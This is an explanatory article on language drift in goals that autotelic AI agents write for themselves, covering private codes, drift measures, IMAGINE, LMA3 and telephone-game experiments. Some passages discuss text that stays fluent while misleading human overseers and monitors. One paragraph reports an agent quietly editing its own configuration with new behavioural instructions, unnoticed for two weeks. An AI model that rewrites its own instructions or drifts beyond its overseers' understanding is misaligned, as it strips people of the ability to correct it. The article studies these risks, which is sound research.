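# Language drift and loss of human readability in self-generated goal descriptions

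## What a self-generated goal description is and how it can stop being readable

An autotelic agent is an AI system that sets its own goals and learns by pursuing them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposed the term, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal), for agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. Some of these agents represent goals as coordinates or images. Others write them as English sentences, formal statements or code. A goal description is the text in which an agent states what it will try to achieve, and a typical one is "Put the cylinder in the drawer." More recent agents, such as the one in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), run on large language models and write whole tasks for themselves in ordinary language.

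A person can usually read an agent's goal descriptions at first, but may not be able to after the agent has invented, recombined and optimized them over a long run. Language drift happens when a trained system's language moves away from the human language it started from. Readability here means how well a person who took no part in the training can tell what the text means. The best-known examples of drift come from agents that message each other in games with a fixed aim, so they apply to self-chosen goals only by analogy.

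### The goal loop

Colas and colleagues give a general algorithm for autotelic agents. When the goals are sentences, one round of it runs like this:

1. The agent observes its surroundings and proposes a goal, for instance "grow any blue object".
2. It attempts the goal. A policy, the learned rule that picks each next action, takes in both the current situation and the description. The agent stores a record of what happened.
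3. A judge, which Colas and colleagues call the goal-achievement function, checks the record against the description and returns a reward. For a sentence, the judge can be a simple classifier: either the state of the world fits the sentence or it does not.
4. The agent improves its policy from the reward. It may also revise its encoding of goals, the judge itself and the rule by which it picks the next goal.
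5. It builds new goals from old ones. According to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), autotelic agents generally widen their range by sampling from goals they have already achieved.

Many agents use hindsight relabelling before the judging step. An agent that tried to grow something blue but grew something red can record the attempt as a success at "grow any red object", which lets it learn from the failed attempt. The agent therefore attaches some descriptions to its behaviour after acting.

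Agents vary widely in how much control they have over the text of their goals. In the simplest autotelic agents, engineers fix the encoding, the range of possible goals and the judge, and the agent only chooses among those goals. In more ambitious designs, the agent learns all three, and an oddity in one stored description can pass into the goals the agent builds from it.

### Three readers, two of which affect the reward

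The policy acts on a goal description, the judge uses it to score the attempt, and a human overseer may read it to find out what the agent is trying to do. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact encoding paired with a function that measures progress, and their definition doesn't mention a person. On their account, a goal gets its meaning from the judge, which determines what the world looks like once the agent has succeeded, and from the policy, which determines what the agent does to get there.

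The reward depends only on the policy and the judge, so it does not change if a sentence becomes unintelligible to the overseer while the policy and judge still treat it consistently. Something else, called an anchor, must therefore keep the text readable to humans. Examples include human-written samples, a penalty for diverging from the original model, or an outside judge.

Common training methods differ in how much of an anchor they provide. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers give a model example texts and adjust its weights to make those texts more probable. The examples are an anchor if people wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more probable. When the score depends only on the result, as it often does, all wordings that lead to the same result score equally.

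Self-play, in which a learner plays all the roles in a game or several learners train only with one another, loosens the tie further. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score one point if they choose the same one. Strangers who pick at random score 0.1 on average. Agents that train together settle on an arbitrary convention about which lever to choose, and score 1.0 every time. In the experiment, these agents failed when Hu and colleagues paired them with agents from separate training runs.

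### Swapping "push red" and "push blue"

The same thing can happen to words. Researchers study this in the sender-receiver game, and *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes the game formally. A sender makes an observation *o* and sends a message *m* to a receiver, which takes an action *a*. Both receive the same reward, R(*o*, *a*). The message does not appear in the reward, so the agents have no incentive to keep the language they started with.

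*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) gives a nearly minimal example. An instructor sees either a triangle or a square. An executor sees only the instructor's message and can press a red or a blue button. The pair earns a point if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square. The instructor has two messages, "push red" and "push blue".

In the literal strategy, the instructor sees a triangle and sends "push red", the executor presses red, and the pair earns its point. In the swapped strategy, the instructor sees a triangle and sends "push blue". The executor has come to treat "push blue" as the signal for the red button, presses red, and the pair earns the same point. Squares work the same way in reverse. Let *q* be the probability that the instructor names the right colour, and *r* the probability that the executor follows the words literally.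 The expected reward is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

This equals 1 when both probabilities are 1 or both are 0. It drops to 0 only if one agent swaps the words and the other does not. An English speaker watching the swapped pair would see perfect scores but misunderstand every message. Jacob and colleagues prove, by following the gradient of the reward, that some pairs end up swapped even though the executor began by leaning towards the literal meaning.

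The comparison with an autotelic agent holds only in part. The instructor's messages resemble goal descriptions because they tell another component what to bring about. But the reward in this game is computed without the messages, whereas the judge in the goal loop takes the description as input. Swapping the meanings of "red" and "blue" therefore earns reward in the goal loop only if the judge swaps them too. A judge that learns alongside the policy could do so, but a fixed program or a frozen language model, whose weights don't change while the agent runs, could not. Either would mark "push blue" as a failure when the agent pushes red.

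### Kinds of drift

Structural drift is a change in the form of the language, such as lost grammar, repetition, or needlessly convoluted sentences. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?" when only success at the task matters. A patient reader can still recover the meaning in this case.

In semantic drift, ordinary words come to stand for something else. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained models to describe a picture so that a partner could pick it out from two. One of the models came to use "tree" for the ground and produced the sentence "the tent is in the tree". This kind of drift is harder to notice than broken syntax because the grammar is correct.

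In functional drift, an agent's actions contradict its words. Lu and colleagues mention a negotiating agent that agrees on a deal and then carries out a different trade. Functional and semantic drift can look alike. An agent that writes "push red" and presses blue may have changed the meaning of "red", or it may simply not be doing what it wrote. Consistency helps tell the two apart, because a word with a new meaning leads to the same unexpected action every time.

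Lazaridou and colleagues add a subtler case, which they call pragmatic drift. Their speaker described one of two pictures as "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both. The sentence was grammatical and true, but a human listener could only guess which picture it meant. The speaker's training partner still picked the right one, because the two had come to share a meaning beyond the words, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image. An overseer who read a goal description like this would feel informed but miss the part that matters.

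A goal can be readable and still be bad, which is a separate problem from language drift. "Lift the house with one hand" is readable but impossible. Colas and colleagues point out that large environments contain trivial interactions, impossible ones, and ones with random outcomes, so practice brings no progress. Other goals are feasible but dull. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn of systems that pursue obscure theorems or useless proteins. Still other goals, such as "delete every file on this computer", are clear and feasible but undesirable. Filters for difficulty, interest or harm address these faults, but they may not improve the wording. So a fall in the quality of an agent's goals is not evidence of language drift, and steady quality does not rule it out.

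### KL divergence

Many studies quantify or limit drift with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(*x*) × ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over all outcomes *x*.

Suppose that people who describe where a tent stands write "ground" 90 percent of the time and "tree" 10 percent of the time. A model that does the same has a divergence of zero. If training moves the model to 50 percent each, the divergence from the human distribution is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training reverses the human proportions, and the model writes "tree" 90 percent of the time, the divergence is about 1.76. As the model's probability for "ground" approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. The order of the two distributions also matters. With the 50–50 model as P and the human distribution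 as Q, the divergence is about 0.51 instead of 0.37.

Designers use KL divergence to anchor the trained model to a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. They subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the trained model moves away from the copy.

The divergence depends on which messages are compared. In the earlier example of the swapped pair, if triangles and squares are equally common, the instructor sends "push red" half the time and "push blue" half the time, as a literal instructor would, so the divergence over all messages is zero. For triangles alone it is infinite, because the one message that a literal instructor always sends now has probability zero. If only the receiver changes its interpretation, no statistic computed on the sender's text can detect the change.

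### Ways of measuring drift

The easiest measure to compute is likelihood, the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the text. It detects repetition and broken grammar well. Lazaridou and colleagues also used a model that takes the picture as input, so that a fluent but false description of it scored low. For goal descriptions, likelihood also gives low scores to novel goals written in clean English, and an agent that seeks novelty will produce many of them.

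A second approach compares the output with human text. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), one translation system turns a sentence into English and a second turns that English into German, and the experimenters can compare the English with a human reference translation. Lu and colleagues use a toy version of the sender-receiver game and score both success at the task and agreement with a predefined language, so that drift appears as a gap between the two scores. This method is limited for self-chosen goals because a goal that an agent has just invented usually has no human reference to compare it with.

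Cross-play pairs an agent with a partner it did not train with. Private conventions fail immediately in cross-play, as in the lever example. Lazaridou and colleagues tested a speaker that learned from reward alone and never saw English. On the harder pictures, it succeeded 98 percent of the time with the listener it had trained with, but only 50 percent of the time with human listeners, which is chance when there are two pictures. This is an extreme case, because the speaker had no human language to drift away from. Testing with people is expensive, but a listener that the researchers had trained on human captions and then frozen predicted the human results fairly well.

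In the last method, an outside reader predicts what follows from the text. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift in reasoning models as expected KL divergence from human language. Because this can't be computed directly, they use other language models as readers. They cut off a model's written reasoning at ten points and have three other models guess the final answer from each fragment, without the question. A guess counts if it matches the answer the model eventually gave, even if that answer was wrong. Sullivan and Koller concede that the readers have also drifted somewhat, so they average over all three, reasoning that different models are unlikely to have drifted in the same direction.

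Their experiment concerns reasoning text, but the same design would work for goals if a reader were shown the description and asked which outcome the agent will work towards. That test would expose the swapped buttons, which a clarity rating would miss. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and five models from 2025 scored at least 97 percent of the maximum. "Push red" would get a 4 on that scale whichever button the agent then pressed.

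### Why readability matters

Overseers can check only goals that they understand, and understanding matters as much for guiding an agent as for keeping it safe. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, ask how an agent that decides everything for itself could be useful to anyone, and answer that people must be able to influence how it represents its goals or which goals it picks. That is difficult when the goal descriptions have a shared meaning only among the agent's own components.

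Readability alone does not ensure that people notice when an agent changes its own instructions. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that OpenClaw, an autonomous software agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and that nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

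Hughes and colleagues make intelligibility part of their definition of open-endedness, the capacity of a system to go on producing new things. They define it relative to an observer who tries to predict the system's output. The output is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there is always some later item with a higher expected prediction error. It is learnable if seeing more of the history lowers the expected error on any given future item. An open-ended system must satisfy both conditions. A television that shows random noise fails the first, because once the observer has learned that it is noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps being switched to arbitrary new channels fails the second, because past channels don't help predict the next one. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers. If people can no longer follow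 what a system produces, they lose the ability to oversee it, and by this definition the system also stops being open-ended for them.

However, being learnable is a weaker condition than being readable. Someone who watched the swapped pair for a while would work out that "push blue" means the red button and could then predict its behavior easily, but the text would still mislead every newcomer. Drift that never settles is worse because, much as with the switched channels, the meanings an observer learned last month are of little use this month.

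Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition and suggest complexity budgets, which would cap how much successive outputs may change so that people can keep up with evaluating them. They expect such safeguards to involve a trade-off, because they think an open-ended system cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety at once.

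## IMAGINE: new goals made by recombining known words

IMAGINE is an early autotelic agent that makes up new goals in words. According to the survey by Colas and colleagues, most earlier agents could pursue only goals that resembled something they had already experienced, which limited what they could discover. A sentence can describe an event that has never happened, so Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, gave their agent a rule for building new sentences out of old ones. The evidence concerns goal descriptions themselves, but the experiments measured learning and exploration, and nobody asked human readers how they understood the sentences.

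### The Playground world and the social partner

The agent acts in Playground, a flat square world that holds three objects at a time. The objects come in 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Each object is red, blue or green. The agent can move, grasp objects and let go of them. It can also make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants grow by bringing them water. Furniture never grows.

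A small grammar generates descriptions of the 256 goals achievable in this world. Each description starts with one of three verbs, as in "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow any animal".

The agent starts with no words and contains no pretrained language model. It learns from a social partner, a program that stands in for a parent but never gives orders or rewards. When the agent picks a goal, the partner sets up the scene with the necessary objects. When the attempt ends, the partner describes what the agent has achieved, whether or not the agent was aiming for it. If the description is "you grasp red door", the agent drops the "you" and stores "grasp red door" as a goal for later.

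The partner's descriptions also train the agent's judge. Each description is paired with the final scene it fits to make a positive example, and every known goal that the partner left out becomes a negative example for the same scene. A small network, the language encoder, turns each sentence into a list of 100 numbers. It is trained together with the judge, and the policy uses the same encoding, so the agent gets its word meanings from the partner.

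Colas and colleagues kept 64 of the 256 descriptions out of the partner's repertoire to use as a test. These include all sentences about growing plants, all sentences containing the word "flower", and a few combinations such as "grasp red tree".

### The word-swap rule

The agent invents goals with a fixed rule, which takes its inspiration from research on how children learn to substitute words in familiar phrases:

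1. Compare the known sentences. If two of them differ by exactly one word, treat the two differing words as equivalent.
2. Take a known sentence and replace one of its words with an equivalent word.
3. Keep the result if it isn't already a known goal.

Suppose the agent's known goals include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". Only the verbs differ, so "grasp" and "grow" count as equivalent. If the agent also has the goal "grasp green tree", it can produce "grow green tree". The partner never utters this sentence, but the goal is feasible because a tree grows when the agent brings it water. The same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which is impossible. The rule compares only words, so it can't distinguish feasible goals from impossible ones.

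Some swaps also break the grammar. Because "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" differ by only one word, IMAGINE treats "any" and "red" as equivalent, and so turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

Once the partner has uttered every sentence in its repertoire, the rule yields 136 new ones. The supplement to the paper lists them all, and they fall into four groups:

| Invented goals | Number | Example |
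|---|---|---|
| Achievable | 56 | grow green tree |
| Growing furniture or supplies (impossible) | 56 | grow red lamp |
| Going to a place the world does not define (impossible) | 12 | go right top |
| Ungrammatical | 12 | grasp red blue thing |

Of the invented goals, 41 percent are achievable. Colas and colleagues report 45 percent, which is the share when ungrammatical sentences are excluded. Far more of the goals seem readable than achievable, since a person can make sense of all but the last 12. "Grow red lamp" is clear, and most people would read "go right top" as a clumsy "go top right", which is a real region of the world.

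The 56 achievable sentences are all in the withheld set of 64. The other eight contain "flower", a word the partner never uses, so the rule can't produce them.

### Learning with and without invented goals

Once imagination is switched on, the agent draws its goals equally from the partner's sentences and its own. Agents that invented goals succeeded 76 percent of the time on the withheld goals, compared with 51 percent for agents that did not. Success was about 95 percent on the goals the partner describes.

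For example, the partner teaches the agent to grow animals but never mentions that plants can grow. Before the agent starts inventing goals, it responds to an instruction to grow a plant by bringing food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. When it begins to practise sentences like "grow green tree", its judge rewards it only for bringing water, and over time it brings water more often.

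Invented goals also led to more exploration. Colas and colleagues counted interactions that a person would recognize as purposeful, including futile ones such as taking food to a piece of furniture. Agents with imagination performed more of the interactions that the partner never describes, including futile ones, than agents without it, and about as many of the interactions that the partner does describe.

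The quality of the sentences mattered. Colas and colleagues compared the rule with four alternatives:

- An ideal version produced all 64 withheld goals and nothing else. The ordinary rule did about as well on the withheld goals, despite all its impossible sentences.
- A version that discarded half of the invented goals still beat having no imagination.
- A version that added a random string of known words for every invented goal outside the withheld set lost its clear advantage over no imagination.
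- Random strings alone did not improve success on the withheld goals at all.

All of these increased exploration of the withheld interactions. But agents that used either kind of random string spent time on meaningless goals, so they performed fewer of the interactions that the partner describes than agents without imagination did. IMAGINE does not use this drop to improve the sentences.

Invented goals helped only if the agent could interpret them. The standard policy processes each object separately, which makes it easier to apply a skill learned on one object to another. An agent whose policy took in the whole scene at once had a success rate on the withheld goals of about 15 percent with imagination and 17 percent without.

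Agents with imagination also did well with a less attentive partner. When the partner was present in a random 10 percent of episodes, they did as well as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. When the same amount of feedback came in the first 10 percent of episodes, they did better still. They also matched the agents without imagination when the partner described only one thing the agent had achieved and one it had not, even if the partner did so in only half the episodes. A fairly small amount of description, especially early on, is therefore enough to make invented goals useful. These tests measured success at the goals and did not check whether any word had changed its meaning.

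### Why the sentences stay readable

The rule can only recombine words the partner has used, and each new sentence keeps the length and almost all the wording of a known one.

Mistakes also don't build up, because the agent makes new sentences only from the partner's sentences. An invented goal isn't added to these unless the partner later utters it, so "Grasp red blue thing" can never be used to build something stranger. The list of possible inventions is finite, and the agent produces most of it early in training, so a longer run would add few new ones.

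Finally, reward in IMAGINE trains the policy but does not affect the wording of goals, because a fixed rule generates the sentences. In the sender-receiver games, by contrast, the sender is learned.

Recombining known words limits the agent to a narrow range of goals. It can't name anything its partner hasn't named, and it can't express a relation between two objects, such as putting a lamp next to a sofa. Colas and colleagues suggest future work with a richer language that includes phrases like "left of". They expect the rule to scale to more realistic language, partly because similar word swaps have helped generate training data for other language systems.

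### Goals that only the agent judges

A closed vocabulary keeps the form of the sentences stable but doesn't guarantee that they keep their meaning. Each new description from the partner helps keep the judge accurate on the goals the partner describes, but invented goals get no such correction. The judge's negative examples come only from known goals, so "grow red lamp" never appears in its training data as a success or a failure. The judge has to generalize from other sentences containing "grow", "red" and "lamp", and the agent then trains on the judge's output.

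The judge is less reliable on goals withheld from the partner's descriptions. Colas and colleagues tested it separately using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false successes and missed ones. It scored 0.98 on the kinds of goals that the partner describes and 0.64 on the withheld ones. Part of the gap comes from the "flower" goals, which it judges badly because its training never included the word. The agent never invents those goals, so the judge probably scores somewhat above 0.64 on the withheld goals that the agent does practise.

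Meanings could therefore shift without anyone noticing. This is an inference, since Colas and colleagues did not track what individual sentences meant over time. Suppose the judge wrongly counts "grow red lamp" as achieved whenever the agent brings water to a red lamp. The policy would learn to do that, and the sentence would come to mean "water the red lamp" for the agent, while an overseer would see the same words as before. The meaning could also change during training, because every update that fits the judge and the encoder to the partner's sentences can alter how they treat sentences the partner never says.

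The results give some reason to think this was not a serious problem in Playground. The judge correctly inferred that plants need water. Success on the withheld goals rose with practice, which would be unlikely if the agent had attached the wrong meanings to most of them. Agents with imagination also took supplies to furniture more often, which is roughly what a person would expect from an agent trying to grow a lamp. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because a success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that can't achieve the described goal from one that is trying to do something else.

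The design also lacks the shared reward that sustains a private code in the swapped-button game. The policy can exploit the judge's errors, but the judge learns from the partner's descriptions and is not rewarded for agreeing with the policy.

As future work, Colas and colleagues propose guarding against meaningless goals by having the agent train several judges and drop the goals on which they disagree. This might catch some invented meanings too, though judges that learn from the same descriptions could make the same mistake. The agent also cannot consider how a person would read its sentences. In their checklist for teachable agents, Sigaud and colleagues mark IMAGINE as having no model of its tutor.

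### Text worlds and a judge that cannot drift

Later agents moved into text worlds, where a program reports everything in writing, as in an old adventure game. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that these worlds suit agents with language goals, because comparing two sentences is easier than comparing a sentence with an image. They also expected recombination to produce many unfeasible goals, which an agent would have to learn to avoid.

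*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tried this in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text world with simple physics and chemistry. A goal is a piece of a room description, such as "a substance called sodium chloride", and the agent achieves it when those exact words appear in the description of the room. A fixed text search replaces the learned judge, so the meaning of a goal can't shift, but a goal can only be something that the program already prints. The agents also reuse goals they have already achieved, and the paper leaves the invention of new ones to future work.

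The partner mattered even more here than in Playground. The standard agent scored about 72 on average when its partner pointed out only relevant achievements, and about 4 without this feedback. It scored zero when the partner described everything the agent had brought about, because it collected around 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, and hardly ever practised the useful ones. These descriptions all came from the world's own text, so a steady supply of literal descriptions does not guarantee useful goals.

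In another experiment in the same study, Teodorescu and colleagues gave an agent a list of 14 useful goals plus 100 nonsense ones, each made of "a substance called" and an invented word. Its score on the useful goals was about 68, not significantly different from the standard agent's 72. Random strings had harmed learning in IMAGINE, but here the agent could pursue a nonsense goal and still achieve something useful by chance. An overseer who watched only the scores would not have noticed that most of the goals were meaningless.

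Impossible goals remained a practical problem. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addressed it in Little-Zoo, a text version of Playground in which 80 percent of the sampled goals are impossible. The agent learns to predict its own chance of success at each goal and practises mainly the goals for which that prediction is changing. It learned to avoid the impossible goals and reached at least 90 percent success in every category of feasible goal. The agent selects from goals that the experimenters supply, so the method filters goals without changing their wording.

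### Taking goal language from human culture

IMAGINE's readable sentences come from a partner with a tiny repertoire. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) propose human culture as a much larger source. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children turn their conversations with adults into tools for their own thinking. An autotelic agent would likewise learn from people's descriptions, explanations and advice, and produce similar language for itself.

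On this view, the word-swap rule already passes on a little culture. The partner talks about objects, their colours and what one can do with them, and the invented goals use the same categories. Large language models could pass on far more, because they have been trained on huge amounts of human writing, and a later agent, LMA3, uses one to write its goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left unmodified coding assistants on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. The assistants stated their own goals in English, though one talked of hopping from "sentinel" to "sentinel", its name for eight cubes it had placed around a monument.

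Human culture would anchor agents' language more broadly than a scripted partner, but less exactly. Colas and colleagues call language models imperfect models of culture and warn that they spread falsehoods and harmful biases. Inherited ideas can also hold back discovery, as the belief that the Sun circles the Earth held back astronomy. The researchers therefore want agents to be able to revise their cultural models based on their own experience. This would make the agents more independent, but also allow their language to drift from ours.

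Colas and colleagues note that children's speech to themselves becomes shorter as they internalize it, until it turns into silent inner speech. If an agent abbreviated its goals in the same way, people who had not followed its development might find them hard to read. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment on this point.

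## LMA3: goals written and judged by a frozen language model

LMA3 puts the proposal to learn goals from human culture into practice, using a pretrained language model instead of a scripted partner. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to describe what the agent has just achieved, propose new goals, and judge whether the agent has reached them. ChatGPT's weights stay frozen throughout. The experiments examine the goal descriptions themselves, but only its judgments of success were checked against human opinion.

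### One goal, start to finish

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. At each step, the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 available commands, and the game returns a text response. Every episode starts from the same kitchen, and the same commands always have the same effects.

One goal from the paper is "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard". A goal like this passes through the agent in four steps:

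1. **Proposal.** ChatGPT receives a record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already achieved. It writes a new goal and picks two to four goals from the list as steps towards it. Here it picked "pick up the yellow apple" and "take the yellow potato", followed by "place the yellow potato in the kitchen cabinet" and "place the yellow apple in the cupboard".
2. **Attempt.** The agent keeps a dictionary that pairs each goal description with a sequence of commands that achieved it. It runs the sequences for the four subgoals in order, sometimes cutting the last part short. It spends any remaining steps on random commands, favouring those it has rarely tried.
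3. **Description.** ChatGPT reads the record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. The list need not mention the cupboard. If the agent opened the fridge along the way, "open the fridge" may appear.
4. **Judgement.** In a separate call, ChatGPT checks the record against the main goal, the subgoals and the new descriptions. Descriptions that pass go into the dictionary with the commands that led to them. If a description is already there, the agent keeps whichever sequence is shorter.

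For the first 4,000 episodes the agent only practises goals from its dictionary, and the proposals start after that.

A person can follow all of this, although the wording is loose. "Cupboard" and "kitchen cabinet" presumably mean the same piece of furniture, but the dictionary matches exact wording, so it treats them as different goals. "Rearrange" also suggests that the apple and potato are already in the cupboard, but the subgoals would work just as well if the food were on the counter.

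### What the agent found

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Many are plain, such as "slice a yellow potato". Others use words that never appear in the game, such as "waste food" and "wield the knife". A few are awkward but understandable, such as "put a potato red or yellow in the kitchen cupboard".

Many of the 9,000 are probably different wordings of the same achievement, because the kitchen has so few objects. Colas and colleagues measured variety partly by how many different verbs began the descriptions and how evenly the agent used them, and they note that "grab" and "pick up" count as two verbs. ChatGPT's proposed goals were less varied than its descriptions, and most were recipes. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen's narrow scope.

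The researchers also compared LMA3 with three reduced versions and with a conventional agent that trained on 69 goals they had written. The full version's prompt for describing episodes has elaborate examples, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", while all the reduced versions use simple ones, such as "roast a white onion".

| Version | Share of the 69 goals achieved | Variety of goals found |
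|---|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% | Highest |
| Simple examples | 99% | Lower |
| Simple examples, no proposed goals | 98% | Slightly lower again |
| Simple examples, no step-by-step reasoning | 96% | Much lower |
| Conventional agent | 100% | Limited to the 69 goals |

The percentages for LMA3 come from searching the agent's stored command sequences with a program that recognizes the 69 goals. Success was lower when measured by the agent's own descriptions, because the agent had sometimes achieved a goal but recorded it under a different description.

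The elaborate examples also produced more goals that combine several actions or name categories like "ingredient". The style of a frozen model's goals therefore depends heavily on what engineers put in the prompt. Mistakes in the prompt can carry over too. The simple examples include "find at the laundry room" and "go the pantry", so broken grammar in a goal would not necessarily indicate drift.

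To check ChatGPT's judgments, people labelled 100 episodes, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. ChatGPT missed about 9 percent of the successes and wrongly accepted about 9 percent of the failures. Nobody checked separately whether the descriptions were accurate or whether a newcomer would understand them. The judge provides a second check on the descriptions, but it is the same model that wrote them, so it may repeat the same misreadings.

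### What frozen weights prevent

Unlike the senders in the sender-receiver games, ChatGPT does not learn from reward. Success only adds an entry to the dictionary, and given the same prompt, ChatGPT would be just as likely to write a particular description in the last episode as in the first. The agent therefore can't develop a private code through training.

Two other features help keep the text readable. When ChatGPT describes an episode, its prompt contains the game's text and a fixed set of examples but none of the agent's earlier descriptions, so an odd phrase from one episode does not carry over into the next description. The judge's prompt also includes the goal "do xx", with the explanation that it makes no sense and so can't be achieved. IMAGINE had no such filter, so it could practise nonsensical goals such as "grasp red blue thing".

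The behaviour attached to a sentence can change even when the model's weights are frozen. Suppose the agent has a correct sequence of eight commands for "cook two red ingredients". It then cooks a single red apple in five commands, and the judge wrongly accepts this. The shorter sequence replaces the correct one, and from then on the agent cooks one apple whenever it pursues the goal. A correct sequence can replace it only if it is at least as short. If the judge had an independent 9 percent chance of wrongly accepting each failure, the chance of at least one false success in ten failed attempts would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. The real figure may be quite different, since errors on similar episodes are unlikely to be independent. Colas and colleagues did not track whether the meanings of goals changed in this way, as the meaning of "grow red lamp" could in IMAGINE.

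The wording of new goals can also drift, because ChatGPT receives the agent's earlier goals as input when it proposes the next one. It selects subgoals by number, so their text doesn't change, but it writes a new main goal, which can later serve as a subgoal. Colas and colleagues do not report how the wording changed over the 10,000 episodes. The closest evidence comes from experiments that repeatedly pass other kinds of text through frozen models, and it applies to goals only by analogy.

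### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a human-written text, passed the output to a new instance of the same model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They tested six models with 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

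They measured toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty at every step. For difficulty they used the Gunning-Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs from sentence length and the share of long words. Of the four measures, it comes closest to readability, but it can't detect a word that has changed its meaning.

Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity stayed close to its original distribution when models rephrased, but shifted more when they had more freedom. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Difficulty barely changed after one step but changed a great deal over a whole chain. One starting text was a furious message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had called him a liar. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was a politer note that still ended the friendship, and after 50 rounds of continuing, it was a tribute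 to a dead friend.

To find out whether the texts were settling, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value of a property after 50 steps from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to the value *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |*s*|, so a strong attractor largely erases differences between starting texts. For example, if *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2, a text with a difficulty of 20 would reach 12 after 50 steps and 10.4 after 100, and would continue to approach 10.

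Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Lines fitted to the first ten steps also predicted fairly well where the texts would be after 50. But an attractor describes only one measured property, so the words and subject of a text can keep changing while its difficulty stays at 10.

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, with a difference of between 0.22 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Proposing a new goal from a list of old ones is more like taking inspiration than rephrasing, so LMA3's proposals may be more prone to attraction than paraphrases. That could be another reason why so many of them were recipes, although an experiment in a single small kitchen can't separate the two explanations.

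In one chain, Mistral-7B was continuing a post about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players, and the text degenerated into hashtags without any training. The number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 the text was little more than invented tags like "#DesignWithUserTestingTrainingScaling" with short explanations. Freezing the weights thus prevents reward from causing structural drift, but a model can still amplify an existing tendency when its output is fed back to it.

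### Fluent text with different facts

Other experiments tested whether the content survives. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news report began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the opening described a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. The final sentence is grammatical, and a reader who had not seen the original would have no reason to doubt it.

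Translating through French lost facts much more slowly than translating through Thai. In the most complicated chain, with four intermediate languages and two models, only about 5 percent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily. Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter instructions reduced the loss, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. LMA3 judges goals at temperature 0 but writes them at 0.9, which favours variety.

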